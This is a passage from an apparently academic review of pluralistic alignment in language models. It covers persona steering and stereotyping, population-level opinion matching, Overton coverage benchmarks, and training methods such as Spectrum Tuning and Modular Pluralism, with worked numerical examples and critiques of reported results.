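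For viewpoints that belong to a group, Wu and Bodhwani give a diagnostic that separates the two. Let $P_0$ be the model's distribution of answers when the prompt names nobody, $P_g$ its distribution when the prompt names group $g$, and $P_H^g$ the distribution of answers from the group's own members. With total variation as the distance $D$, the diagnostic is

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g).$$

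It is positive if naming the group brings the answers closer to the group's, and negative if it takes them further away.

Take the residents with limited mobility, who choose A, B and C in shares of 10%, 70% and 20%, and a model that answers 50/30/20 by default. Its distance from the group is 0.4. The table shows three ways its answers might change when the prompt tells it to speak for these residents:

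| Steered answers (A/B/C) | Change from default | Distance from the group | $\Delta_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/10/90 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0/100/0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 40/40/20 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

In the first row, the model relies on the stereotype that people with limited mobility need cars and so oppose any new car-free street. Its answers change a lot and end up almost twice as far from the group's as before. In the second row, they change by the same amount but get closer to the group's. In the third, they change only a little and get closer by the same amount as in the second.

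The improvement can't be larger than the change, by the triangle inequality, so instructions that barely change a model's answers can't make them much more faithful to the group. The model may not need to improve if its default answers already match the group's. Reports should therefore give the diagnostic alongside the final distance, which is still 0.3 in the last two rows.

Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the condition to see if the improvement persists, and including questions on which groups hardly differ. For example, if residents with and without limited mobility have the same opinion of the library's opening hours, any difference between the model's answers for the two groups is an error.

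### What a model can be steered by

The diagnostic requires a distribution of human answers, which is available for only some of the conditions a prompt can contain. For a *group label*, such as "a resident with limited mobility", the distribution comes from a sample of the group who answered the same question.

A reply based on a *stated value*, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first, should be judged on whether it follows from that value, because a value has no list of members to survey. A plan that closed the only road to a clinic would fail this test, however popular it was. People who hold the value are well placed to judge whether a reply follows from it.

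A *role*, such as the city's traffic engineer, may carry responsibilities that have little to do with personal preference, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. The relevant evidence is professional guidance or the decisions people in the role have made.

A prompt can also contain a *person's past answers*, and the model's predictions are then checked against the same person's answers to other questions. People's inconsistency limits how accurate these predictions can be. If someone picks their preferred answer of two only 80% of the time, no model can predict their choices more than 80% of the time.

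### Personas based on group labels

Training text rarely identifies its author as blind, and sighted people write much of the text that mentions blindness. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that a model told to speak as a member of a group will therefore tend to reproduce what outsiders say about that group. Their studies involved 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They compared 100 replies per question from each of four models with answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating those members.

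When models were asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society, their replies were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models) for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On political questions, the counts were 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision, 32 for non-binary people and 15 for White people. GPT-4, speaking about immigration as someone with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when models judged whether a message was toxic, a task where the persona made little difference to their answers. All six measures use the same replies, so these counts overstate the number of independent tests.

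The personas' replies also varied less than those of the groups they represented. Wang and colleagues sorted each reply into one of five positions, and 100 replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 produced gibberish, yet three of the four measures of variety remained below the human level. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the replies closer to those of Black participants, but names helped less for White men and women.

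Those were 2023 models. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, tested mostly newer ones and found that personas can exaggerate differences between groups as well as flatten them. For each survey question, they average the countries' distributions of answers and calculate each country's Jensen–Shannon divergence from that average. The mean over countries and questions, $\mathrm{CD}$, measures how much the countries differ. Their score is

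$$\mathrm{CDP} = \frac{\mathrm{CD}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{CD}_{\text{people}}}.$$

At 100% the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. Lower scores indicate flattening, and higher ones caricature. Four open models each simulated 300 respondents per country, using questions from the World Values Survey for six countries and a personality test for three:

| What the prompt contained | CDP |
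|---|---|
| The country only | 184% to 501% |
| A short persona expanded into a character profile, plus the country | 44% to 99% |
| A detailed list of personal attributes, plus the country | 14% to 59% |

The detailed personas flattened the differences between countries most, yet their answers had the lowest average divergence from people's in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. Choosing a prompt by that measure would therefore usually have meant choosing the one that flattened those differences most. The flattening barely affects the measure because real countries differ much less from each other than the models do from people. When Chae and colleagues moved every country's real answers on the World Values Survey a fifth of the way towards the average, the divergence between countries fell by 38%, but the resulting error was only 0.5% of a typical model's.

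The wording of the prompts may explain part of both distortions. The country-only prompt told the model to answer as an average person from the country, which can reduce the variety within each country and so exaggerate the differences between countries. For example, if 60% of one country and 40% of another choose A over B, and a model always gives each country's majority answer, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two countries' answers rises from 0.029 to 1, about 34 times its true size. The detailed personas had the opposite problem because their attributes came from the same fixed list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans had much the same mix of religions and incomes.

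A CDP of 100% doesn't establish fidelity either. If a model exchanged Kenya's answers for Germany's, its score wouldn't change.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested whether personas bring a model's answers closer to people's. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest could either wait for the host to start or eat while the food is hot. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Six models answered the same questions, with and without a persona matching the participants' country and demographic attributes.

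There were only two options, so the error in the share choosing one of them is the total variation distance, and the reduction in this error is the movement diagnostic. For the three models with exact figures, the averages were:

| Model | Error without a persona | Error with a persona | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.278 | 0.217 | +0.061 |
| Qwen | 0.188 | 0.146 | +0.042 |
| DeepSeek | 0.092 | 0.128 | −0.036 |

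The error rose slightly for Llama and GPT and stayed about the same for Mistral. DeepSeek got worse with a persona but was still closer to people than OLMo or Qwen were.

Participants agreed least about situations set in their own country. A faithful persona for a country would therefore need to give varied answers, especially about that country's customs. The models did this poorly. The highest correlation between the variation in a model's answers across personas and the disagreement among people was 0.24.

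### Following an organization's policy

An organization may want a model to decide cases the way its staff do. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested whether models that reach similar results also weigh the facts similarly. They fitted a regression to each decision-maker's past decisions to estimate how much weight it gave each feature of a case. They then compared the model's weights with the organization's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposed.

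The first study used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The similarity between the court's weights and those of ten models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models with weights more like the court's were also more accurate ($r = 0.85$), so accuracy was a good guide to the underlying policy in this study.

The second study used a German credit dataset, which Weller and Barkett treat as a record of past lending decisions. On 600 cases, half good risks and half bad, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. Rejecting every applicant would have been 50% accurate, so the result shows that very different policies can be about equally bad. It would be more troubling if two models had matched the lender's decisions well for different reasons.

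Weller and Barkett then described the organization's weights in the prompt. On the court cases, this raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68, which is strong evidence that an explicit policy can produce fidelity as well as change. On the credit cases, no model's similarity exceeded 0.21. The five models gave more weight to legitimate features, and the average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But none gave more weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which the past decisions had relied on, and four gave it less.

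Safety training might have caused this, or the models may be bad at adopting a lender's policy; the study can't distinguish the two. If the models were declining to discriminate, many people would welcome their low fidelity, so a fidelity score doesn't show whether a model should follow the policy.

The models' own accounts of their decisions were unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but in the regression, the models relied on it less than the lender had.

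### Using past answers and value profiles

A group label leaves out whatever the group's members disagree about. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested alternatives. A language model read some of a rater's past ratings and wrote a description of the values behind them, called a *value profile*. A second model, trained on other raters, used the profile to predict the rater's remaining ratings. The researchers compared these predictions with ones based on the past ratings themselves, on demographic information, or on nothing about the rater.

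On the four largest datasets, past ratings gave the best predictions. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings, measured by how much each reduced the model's prediction error. Demographic information usually added little, except on OpinionQA, where it did better than the profiles because political affiliation strongly predicts political opinion. The winning system in the 2025 competition on rater disagreement also gained much more from a rater's earlier labels than from demographics.

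A profile lets a reader see why the prediction changes, which a list of ratings does not. Asked whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, the trained model gave "immoral" a probability of 94% for a profile that put the collective good first and 2% for one that stressed individual liberty. In a larger test, Gemini correctly matched two profiles to their predictions 80% to 96% of the time. This was an easy version of the task, because Sorensen and colleagues had selected the profiles whose predictions differed most. The test also checks only whether the predictions fit the written values, not whether they fit the person. Different values can lead to the same ratings, so a profile may describe a rater wrongly even if the model follows it perfectly.

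### Drawing personas in the right proportions

If a model can speak for any group, a developer might try to simulate a population by drawing personas in proportion to the groups' sizes. The calculation behind this is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P(y \mid x, g),$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani explain that the formula requires every person to belong to exactly one group, and that the weights and the groups' answers must describe the same population. Women and cyclists, for example, overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Each persona must also reproduce its group's whole distribution of answers.

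Suppose that 60% of a population belong to one group and 40% to another, and that A has the support of 70% of the first group and 60% of the second. The true share for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.66.$$

If each persona always states its group's majority view, every persona says A, and the simulated share for A is 1.0. The simulation is then at distance 0.34 from the population, even though the developer drew the personas in the right proportions.

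Changing the weights can't fix this, because any mixture of two personas that both always answer A gives 100% for A. If the personas were faithful, the weights would hardly matter, since equal weights would give 65% for A. Nearly all the disagreement in this population is within the groups. Two random people from the whole population disagree 45% of the time, compared with 42% for two members of the first group and 48% for two members of the second.

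Real personas can fail this way. The opinion-survey personas, for example, often gave the same answer 50 times out of 50. Smaller groups would help if their members agreed more, but there would then be fewer respondents to check each persona against.

A model can also simulate individuals. Sorensen and colleagues used 100 value profiles to predict how often two raters would agree about an item. The predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation in measured agreement, though those measurements were noisy because each item had only about five raters.

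A model can also match a population without being steerable. The toy model Lottery gives the city's exact shares regardless of the prompt, so its $\Delta_g$ is zero for every group. In the example with two groups, a model trained only on the overall share for A would learn 66%. That figure is equally consistent with support of 70% and 60% in the two groups, 90% and 30%, or 66% in both, so it would not teach the model how to answer for either group.

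### Who chooses the viewpoint

One argument for steerability is that it lets users decide how a system represents them. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people can read and correct a value profile, which they can't easily do with most systems that model their preferences. They also suggest it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by characteristics they didn't choose, such as their country of birth. Inferring a profile from someone's behaviour can expose values they would rather keep private, so it may be better for people to write their own.

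There is also an economic argument. A drug manufacturer that sponsors a medical chatbot may want doctors to prescribe its products. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can protect users even if every provider has such a motive. In the paper's model, providers commit to how their chatbots will converse, and each user then picks the most useful chatbot. The proof assumes that a weighted combination of the providers' interests comes close to each user's own. If this holds and providers can tailor their chatbots to each user, every user does nearly as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information all the providers share.

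If each provider must offer the same chatbot to everyone, the chatbots can give users no useful information. A provider may withhold facts that would help one user because the same facts would lead another to a decision the provider dislikes. The result for tailored chatbots supports personalization, but it assumes that users can recognize which provider serves them best and make the best use of what it tells them, so someone who prefers flattery to accurate advice may not benefit.

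Stereotyping is a greater danger when someone other than the user chooses the condition. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 used openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" when speaking as a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" when speaking as a White man. If a developer's system guesses users' groups from their names, it could impose such a persona on someone who never asked for it. Borah and colleagues warn that a model may hold a person to a national custom they don't share. They also warn that it may treat a personal preference as decisive and ignore the people affected by that preference.

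Developers who only want a wider range of ideas can avoid demographic labels. Wang and colleagues found that personas built from details such as pets and favourite meals produced the most distinct responses for three of the four models. Star signs and personality types did well for the fourth.

Users who choose the viewpoint themselves can still get one-sided answers. A resident who always tells the model to argue for C will get a better case for C as fidelity improves, and may never read the case for A or B. That is fine for someone preparing for a debate, but less so for someone deciding how to vote. The model could mention the other positions before arguing for C, but the instruction doesn't specify them.

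## Covering the range of views in one answer

Overton pluralism requires a single answer to present all the reasonable views. Unlike with steering, users don't need to know which viewpoints to request, and they don't have to ask again to see the others.

Variety across samples can't do this for a person who reads one sample. The table compares three of the toy models when the prompt states no viewpoint. The middle columns give the average share of the three positions that a reader would meet:

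| Model | One reply | Ten replies together | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (A, B or C in shares of 50/30/20) | 33% | 95% | 1.49 bits |
| List (all three positions every time) | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Advocate (always A) | 33% | 33% | 0 bits |

Lottery matches the city's split of views exactly, but it shows each user only one view. List shows every user all three views, but it is useless as a simulated public. A researcher who questioned it 1,000 times in place of 1,000 residents would get the same overview every time, whether the city was split 50/30/20 or 20/30/50.

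Lottery's entropy would fall to zero if further training turned it into either List or Advocate. Someone who reads a single reply would see three times as many positions if it became List, but no more than before if it became Advocate. A drop in sample variety therefore doesn't show whether readers have lost anything.

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani measure success on this target with two fractions. Let $\mathcal{O}_H$ be the set of views that have human support and $\mathcal{O}_M$ the set of views in the model's answer. Then

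$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_M|}.$$

Suppose an answer to the street question lists A, B and two views that nobody holds. It includes two of the three supported views, so its coverage is 2/3. Two of its four views have support, so its validity is 1/2.

Coverage and validity are each easy to maximize alone. An answer that argues only for A has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 1/3, while one that lists A, B, C and 27 invented views has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 1/10. Both equal 1 only when the answer contains exactly the views in the Overton window, as the original definition requires.

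The fractions also depend on what counts as one view. If the first answer repeated A in other words and a program counted the paraphrase as another supported view, validity would rise from 2/4 to 3/5. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing duplicates. Splitting a view also changes the result. Suppose the reference list divides B into exemptions for people with limited mobility and exemptions for delivery vans. An answer that mentions A and the exemption for limited mobility now covers two views out of four instead of two out of three.

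### Who decides what is reasonable

Wu and Bodhwani want datasets to record who proposed each view on the reference list, who judged whether it belonged there, and any disagreement among the judges. They also advise looking for views that models rarely produce.

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has either evidence or popular support. If 30% of residents believed that car-free streets spread disease, that belief would qualify because it is popular. A traffic engineer's forecast would also qualify if the evidence supported it, even if hardly anyone had heard of it. A developer who builds the list of answers from a survey will find the belief about disease but miss the forecast.

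An answer can cover every reasonable view and still mislead through *false balance*, giving positions equal room when their support is very unequal. List devotes a paragraph each to A, B and C, so a reader might conclude that the city is split into thirds. To avoid this, Sorensen and colleagues propose stating the support for each view.

Stating how much support each view has works well for the street question, provided that the numbers come from a survey and not from the model's guess. It is harder when a question is partly factual. The share of people who think a vaccine is dangerous isn't evidence that it is, so the answer would have to describe the evidence separately. Stating support also lets a developer emphasize a view without misleading readers about its popularity. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a tool for public deliberation may deliberately highlight neglected positions.

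### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the people who hold a view decide whether an answer covers it. They recruited 1,208 participants who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were on political issues, such as gun control, and 45 were on everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant received three questions and, for each one, wrote a short statement of their own view and rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 on how far the answer represented their perspective. Participants also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by others.

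An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online deliberation system, used these votes to group people who had voted alike, and each group represented a viewpoint. The algorithm chose the number of groups separately for each question. On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements by others in their own group and 49% of those from outside it. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4, and a model's score was its average coverage over all the questions.

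The algorithm found six viewpoints on gun control. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, a call for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%). Its coverage was therefore 0.33, or 0.66 when viewpoints are weighted by their share of participants. The other seven models' answers covered none.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1 across all questions. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score is still only 0.69. The differences between models were small, and only the lowest scorer, Google's Gemma 3-27B, differed significantly from the average. The ranking also depended on the topic. DeepSeek V3 came first on everyday values and last on politics, while o4-mini came first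 on politics and second to last on everyday values.

Part of the shortfall comes from how the benchmark counts viewpoints. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm could place one person in a group alone. For the question on gay conversion therapy, the published figures imply that two groups contained 50 of the 61 participants and that the other eleven "viewpoints" were one person each, too few to represent a significant share of the population. A model that satisfied only the two large groups scored 0.15.

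Weighting viewpoints by size avoids this, but the models still did poorly. Seven of the eight scored below 0.52, the score a model would get by covering only the largest viewpoint on each question. The rating scale may be partly responsible. Someone who wants stricter gun laws might give a 3 to an answer that spends one paragraph on their view and five on other people's, although that is what an Overton-pluralistic answer should do. The benchmark also doesn't measure validity, so an answer loses no points for including invented positions as long as people who hold the real ones still feel represented.

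To make the benchmark cheaper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions from each person's written statement and ratings of other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for using the mean of the person's other ratings.

They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores, but this greatly overstates the agreement. In each run, they replaced the human ratings of one model and kept those of the other seven, so most of the ranking couldn't change. Inserting that one model at a random place would give 0.84 on average. Ranking all eight models by the paper's listed scores for Gemini's predictions gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the disagreement concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks first by Gemini's predictions and seventh by people's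 ratings. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68, which is still too weak for a developer to choose between similar models without asking people.

### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train small models to give several views even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. A model first learns from 16,000 examples to use a fixed format, a list of perspectives followed by a summary. It then writes a group of answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average.

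The reward gives up to 1.5 points for covering a list of reference views, up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition, and up to 0.2 for following the format. To measure coverage, a small network compares the meaning of each view in the answer with that of each reference view. The program then pairs the answer's views with the reference views one to one, so a single vague sentence can't count as several views.

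On the street question, this reward would give the answer with A, B and two invented positions 1.2 points for coverage and the full 0.3 for avoiding repetition, the same as an answer with only A and B. The reward has no term for validity, so a model can add distinct guesses without penalty, and might gain if one matches. The repetition term does prevent padding. When Fu and colleagues removed it, answers kept getting longer during training, with no gain in coverage.

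They tested the models on held-out prompts from their own dataset, where a classifier estimated how strongly each answer implied the reference views. They also used an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The untrained models received an explicit request for several views:

| Model | Own test (out of 100) | Overton benchmark (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
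| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, prompted | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On the paper's own test, the trained models beat GPT-5.4 and Modular Pluralism, a system of several cooperating models, which also scored 39.2. On the other benchmark, the gains are much smaller and GPT-5.4 beats both trained models, though a model with 3 billion parameters comes impressively close.

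The difference between the tests matters because of where the reference views came from. Fu and colleagues call theirs "human reference perspectives", but they took them from ValuePrism, a dataset of views written by a language model and reviewed by people. They removed duplicates, and where a prompt had only three or four views, they had another model write more, which people also reviewed. Reviewers can reject a silly view, but their approval doesn't show how many people hold a view or which views the models left out. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the views may favour the values of majority groups. The other benchmark is better evidence on this point because its viewpoints come from participants' own statements and votes.

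### Does one longer answer replace several?

Post-training often makes a model's samples more alike. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of this loss of diversity is only apparent. In their account, the model stops giving useless answers and combines the content of several earlier answers into one longer one. If so, training has turned something like Lottery into something like List.

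They compared Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, before and after post-training. One set of prompts contained 434 yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict, and another contained 50 open questions, such as how to manage one's time. They drew five answers per question and measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers have in common. GPT-4 rated quality from 1 to 5. These are the results for the yes-or-no questions:

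| Model | Words per answer | Similarity between answers | Helpfulness | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before post-training | 37 | 0.17 | 2.21 | 1.49 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 412 | 0.36 | 4.78 | 4.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 0.45 | 4.37 | 3.08 |

To check whether anything useful was lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how much of each earlier answer's content also appeared in an answer from Llama 2 Chat. On the open questions, earlier answers with content that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful. The researchers also sorted replies to the yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most replies took one side before post-training. Afterwards, many more presented both, and the five replies to each question were more consistent.

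This is good evidence that answers can vary less across samples while each one covers a wider range of views. Lake and colleagues describe the change as a move from distributional to Overton pluralism, but they never compared the answers with a population's opinions. Their experiment showed a fall in output diversity, and the earlier model's answers may not have matched any population's opinions.

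The test was also easy for the chat model. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 suppressed uncommon answers. If a model chooses A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, five samples at 0.5 would contain no C 57% of the time. A view that the earlier model gave only occasionally could have disappeared in post-training without anyone noticing. GPT-4 also judged helpfulness, and it might rate an unpopular opinion as unhelpful because of its content.

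The argument is weakest for short answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, and less deep, yet they resembled each other more. They lacked the extra length that is supposed to make up for similarity, although Lake and colleagues didn't report which sides they took. Even one sentence can cover the range by naming positions without arguing for them. But when a survey allows only one letter, or a user asks for only one recommendation, the answer has no room for other views. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models that must commit to one recommendation also tend to repeat it, so the reader sees little variety across answers either.

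Lake and colleagues make no strong claim about contested questions of value. They exclude subjective questions related to identity and warn that their results don't show that models will handle diverse viewpoints well where the stakes are high. Their category "both" is also a crude measure of range. An answer that presents the cases for and against car-free streets would count as "both" while leaving out B, the position with exemptions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues criticize the yes-or-no format as unrealistic, and their gun control question had six viewpoints. For some questions, "both" isn't desirable. The yes-or-no set includes a question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and giving each side equal room there would be false balance.

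The low scores on the Overton benchmark show that long answers from post-trained models leave out many views that people hold. The scores don't refute Lake and colleagues, because the benchmark didn't include any models from before post-training, which might have covered even fewer views. To settle the dispute, researchers would need a list of the views people hold on each contested question. They could then count how many appear in one answer from the post-trained model and how many appear in a large batch of answers from the same model before post-training.

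## Methods judged by targets they were not built for

Researchers usually test a method only on the target they designed it for, but in a few experiments they have measured the same models on several targets.

### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) sets three aims for prompts that have many acceptable answers. *In-context steerability* is the ability to use new information in the prompt, such as a few of a person's earlier answers, to override what the model would otherwise predict. This differs from using examples to bring out what the model already knows, as when three solved translations show that the task is to translate. *Valid output coverage* is how much of the range of acceptable answers appears across repeated samples, whereas Overton coverage is measured within a single answer. *Distributional alignment* means matching a target distribution, such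 as a population's opinions or random draws from an urn.

The researchers compiled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources and gave them all the same format, with a description, optional inputs and a series of outputs. In many tasks, all the outputs come from one person. Training works as follows:

1. The program picks a task and shuffles its examples.
2. It writes out the description followed by the examples, but leaves out the description a fifth of the time.
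3. The model learns to predict each output from everything before it. Errors on the description and inputs don't count, and neither do errors on the first output if the description is missing.
4. The model goes through the data only once, which helps to keep its probabilities realistic.

Suppose a training sequence contains one resident's answers to questions about transport, starting with the car-free streets. At the first question, the model has no information about this resident, so its error over many such sequences is lowest if it predicts the share of the city's residents who gave each answer, as in training on survey answers. This trains the model to match a population. At the next question, about bus lanes, the prompt includes the resident's first answer, and the model has to adjust its prediction to this person. Later answers therefore train it to be steerable.

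Sorensen and colleagues first tested what ordinary post-training does to steerability. They compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used whichever of three prompt formats suited each instruction-tuned model best. Out of 76 comparisons, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training optimizes. On eight tests of general capability, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons, stayed the same in 13 and fell in 2. (Both sets of published counts are one short of their totals.)

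Much of the damage from instruction tuning was overconfidence. When the prompt contained a World Values Survey respondent's other answers, the pretrained Gemma predicted the next answer correctly 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%. But the average loss, which is higher when a model gives the actual answer a lower probability, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, equivalent to the typical probability of the actual answer falling from about 22% to 2%. Overconfidence alone can't explain the 35 drops in accuracy, because making a distribution sharper doesn't change its most probable answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, but they leave the cause open.

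They then applied Spectrum Tuning to the pretrained versions and tested the resulting models on tasks from sources not used in training. On multiple-choice steering tasks, the method lowered the loss relative to the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it improved accuracy in only three and reduced it in two. It mainly preserved the pretrained models' steerability and made their probabilities more realistic.

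### Where the three aims part

To measure valid output coverage, the researchers drew 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks on which a program could check validity, and counted the distinct valid ones. For distributional alignment, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target on seven datasets, most of them human responses. They also varied the training method. The table gives averages over the three model families, with steering accuracy relative to standard Spectrum Tuning:

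| Version | Steering accuracy | Divergence from target | Distinct valid outputs, description only | Distinct valid outputs, description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Pretrained | 0.99 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Trained on the last output only | 0.99 | 0.103 | 17.1 | 39.6 |
| Trained with other format markers | 1.03 | 0.063 | 28.0 | 33.0 |

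Spectrum Tuning is at least as good as the pretrained model in every column, so the aims can improve together, though they do not in the other rows. Given only a description, the instruction-tuned models produced about twice as many distinct valid outputs as the pretrained models, which produced invalid outputs more than 80% of the time. But the instruction-tuned models' divergence from the target distributions was nearly three times as large.

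The fourth row is the clearest evidence because it changes only which outputs count in training. Divergence worsened, rising by half, and the number of distinct valid outputs from a description fell by more than half. A developer who tested only steering would have missed both problems, because steering accuracy hardly changed. This version trained only on the last output, which always follows several examples, so it got no practice at predicting from a description alone.

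The last row shows a version whose markers for separating descriptions, inputs and outputs were initialized from ordinary brackets instead of from the instruction-tuned model. It matched the target distributions best and had the highest steering accuracy, but with examples in the prompt it gave a third fewer distinct valid outputs than the standard version. Its loss on the steering tasks was also 43% higher, so its probabilities were worse even though it chose the right answer more often.

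The pretrained models' low divergence makes them look better than they are, because Sorensen and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities so that the valid answers summed to 100%. Before rescaling, the pretrained models gave valid answers only about half of their probability. If the invalid half were counted, their total variation distance from any population would be at least 0.5. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers. Spectrum Tuning lowered the divergence in 10 of 21 comparisons with the pretrained models and raised it in one.

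Results on chat prompts were more mixed. People judged whether answers from the Gemma versions were valid. On one set of 100 open-ended prompts, Spectrum Tuning produced more distinct valid answers than either alternative. On another set, it did no better than the pretrained model, and its answers often broke instructions such as "in five words". Models trained with Spectrum Tuning had general capabilities similar to those of the pretrained models and mostly below those of the instruction-tuned ones. None of these tests measured whether a single reply presents several views, so they don't show whether the method helps or harms Overton pluralism.

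### Modular Pluralism and VITAL

An earlier system serves the three targets by switching between three procedures. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, trained six small "community" models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each one comments on the user's question, and a larger main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

- For an Overton answer, it summarizes all six comments.
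- For a steered answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and responds on that basis.
- For a distribution, it computes the probability of each option once per comment, and the system averages the results using the communities' shares of the population as weights.

In their tests, this system did better on average than both the unmodified model and simply asking the model for pluralism, on all three targets. But the best main model depended on the target. With ChatGPT as the main model, the post-trained version matched the most common answer of a US demographic group 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.4% for its presumed predecessor. The predecessor was better at matching national opinion distributions, with a lower Jensen–Shannon distance (0.274 compared with 0.316).

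The choice of communities involved a similar trade-off. Adding models trained on texts about cultures around the world raised ChatGPT's coverage of values from 29% to 38% and slightly reduced its distance from national opinions. But it also made steering towards US groups worse, raising the error score from 0.35 to 0.47.

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, tested the system on health questions, such as whether to abstain from vaccination. Their benchmark has 1,649 situations for Overton pluralism, 15,340 items for steerable pluralism and 1,857 questions for distributional pluralism. These are averages over the post-trained versions of eight models:

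| Method | Values covered in one answer | Accuracy at following a stated value | Entropy on the distributional questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 26.1% | 50.7% | 0.66 |
| Prompt asking for pluralism | 30.5% | 50.3% | 0.78 |
| Modular Pluralism | 20.1% | 42.9% | 1.21 |

Modular Pluralism produced by far the most varied answers to multiple-choice questions, but had the lowest coverage and steering accuracy. A one-sentence prompt achieved higher coverage for every model. Modular Pluralism did relatively better on the distributional questions and was the best method in some settings, although base models with no method added generally came closest to the target distributions.

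Part of the gap in coverage comes from how coverage is measured. A program checks each sentence of an answer for each value, so longer answers have more chances to score, and Modular Pluralism's answers averaged 8.5 sentences compared with 13.2 for the prompted answers. But human judges also preferred the prompted answers. Shetty and colleagues found that the community models' comments together covered about 48% of the values, more than twice as many as the final answers, so the main model left out many of the values when it summarized the comments.

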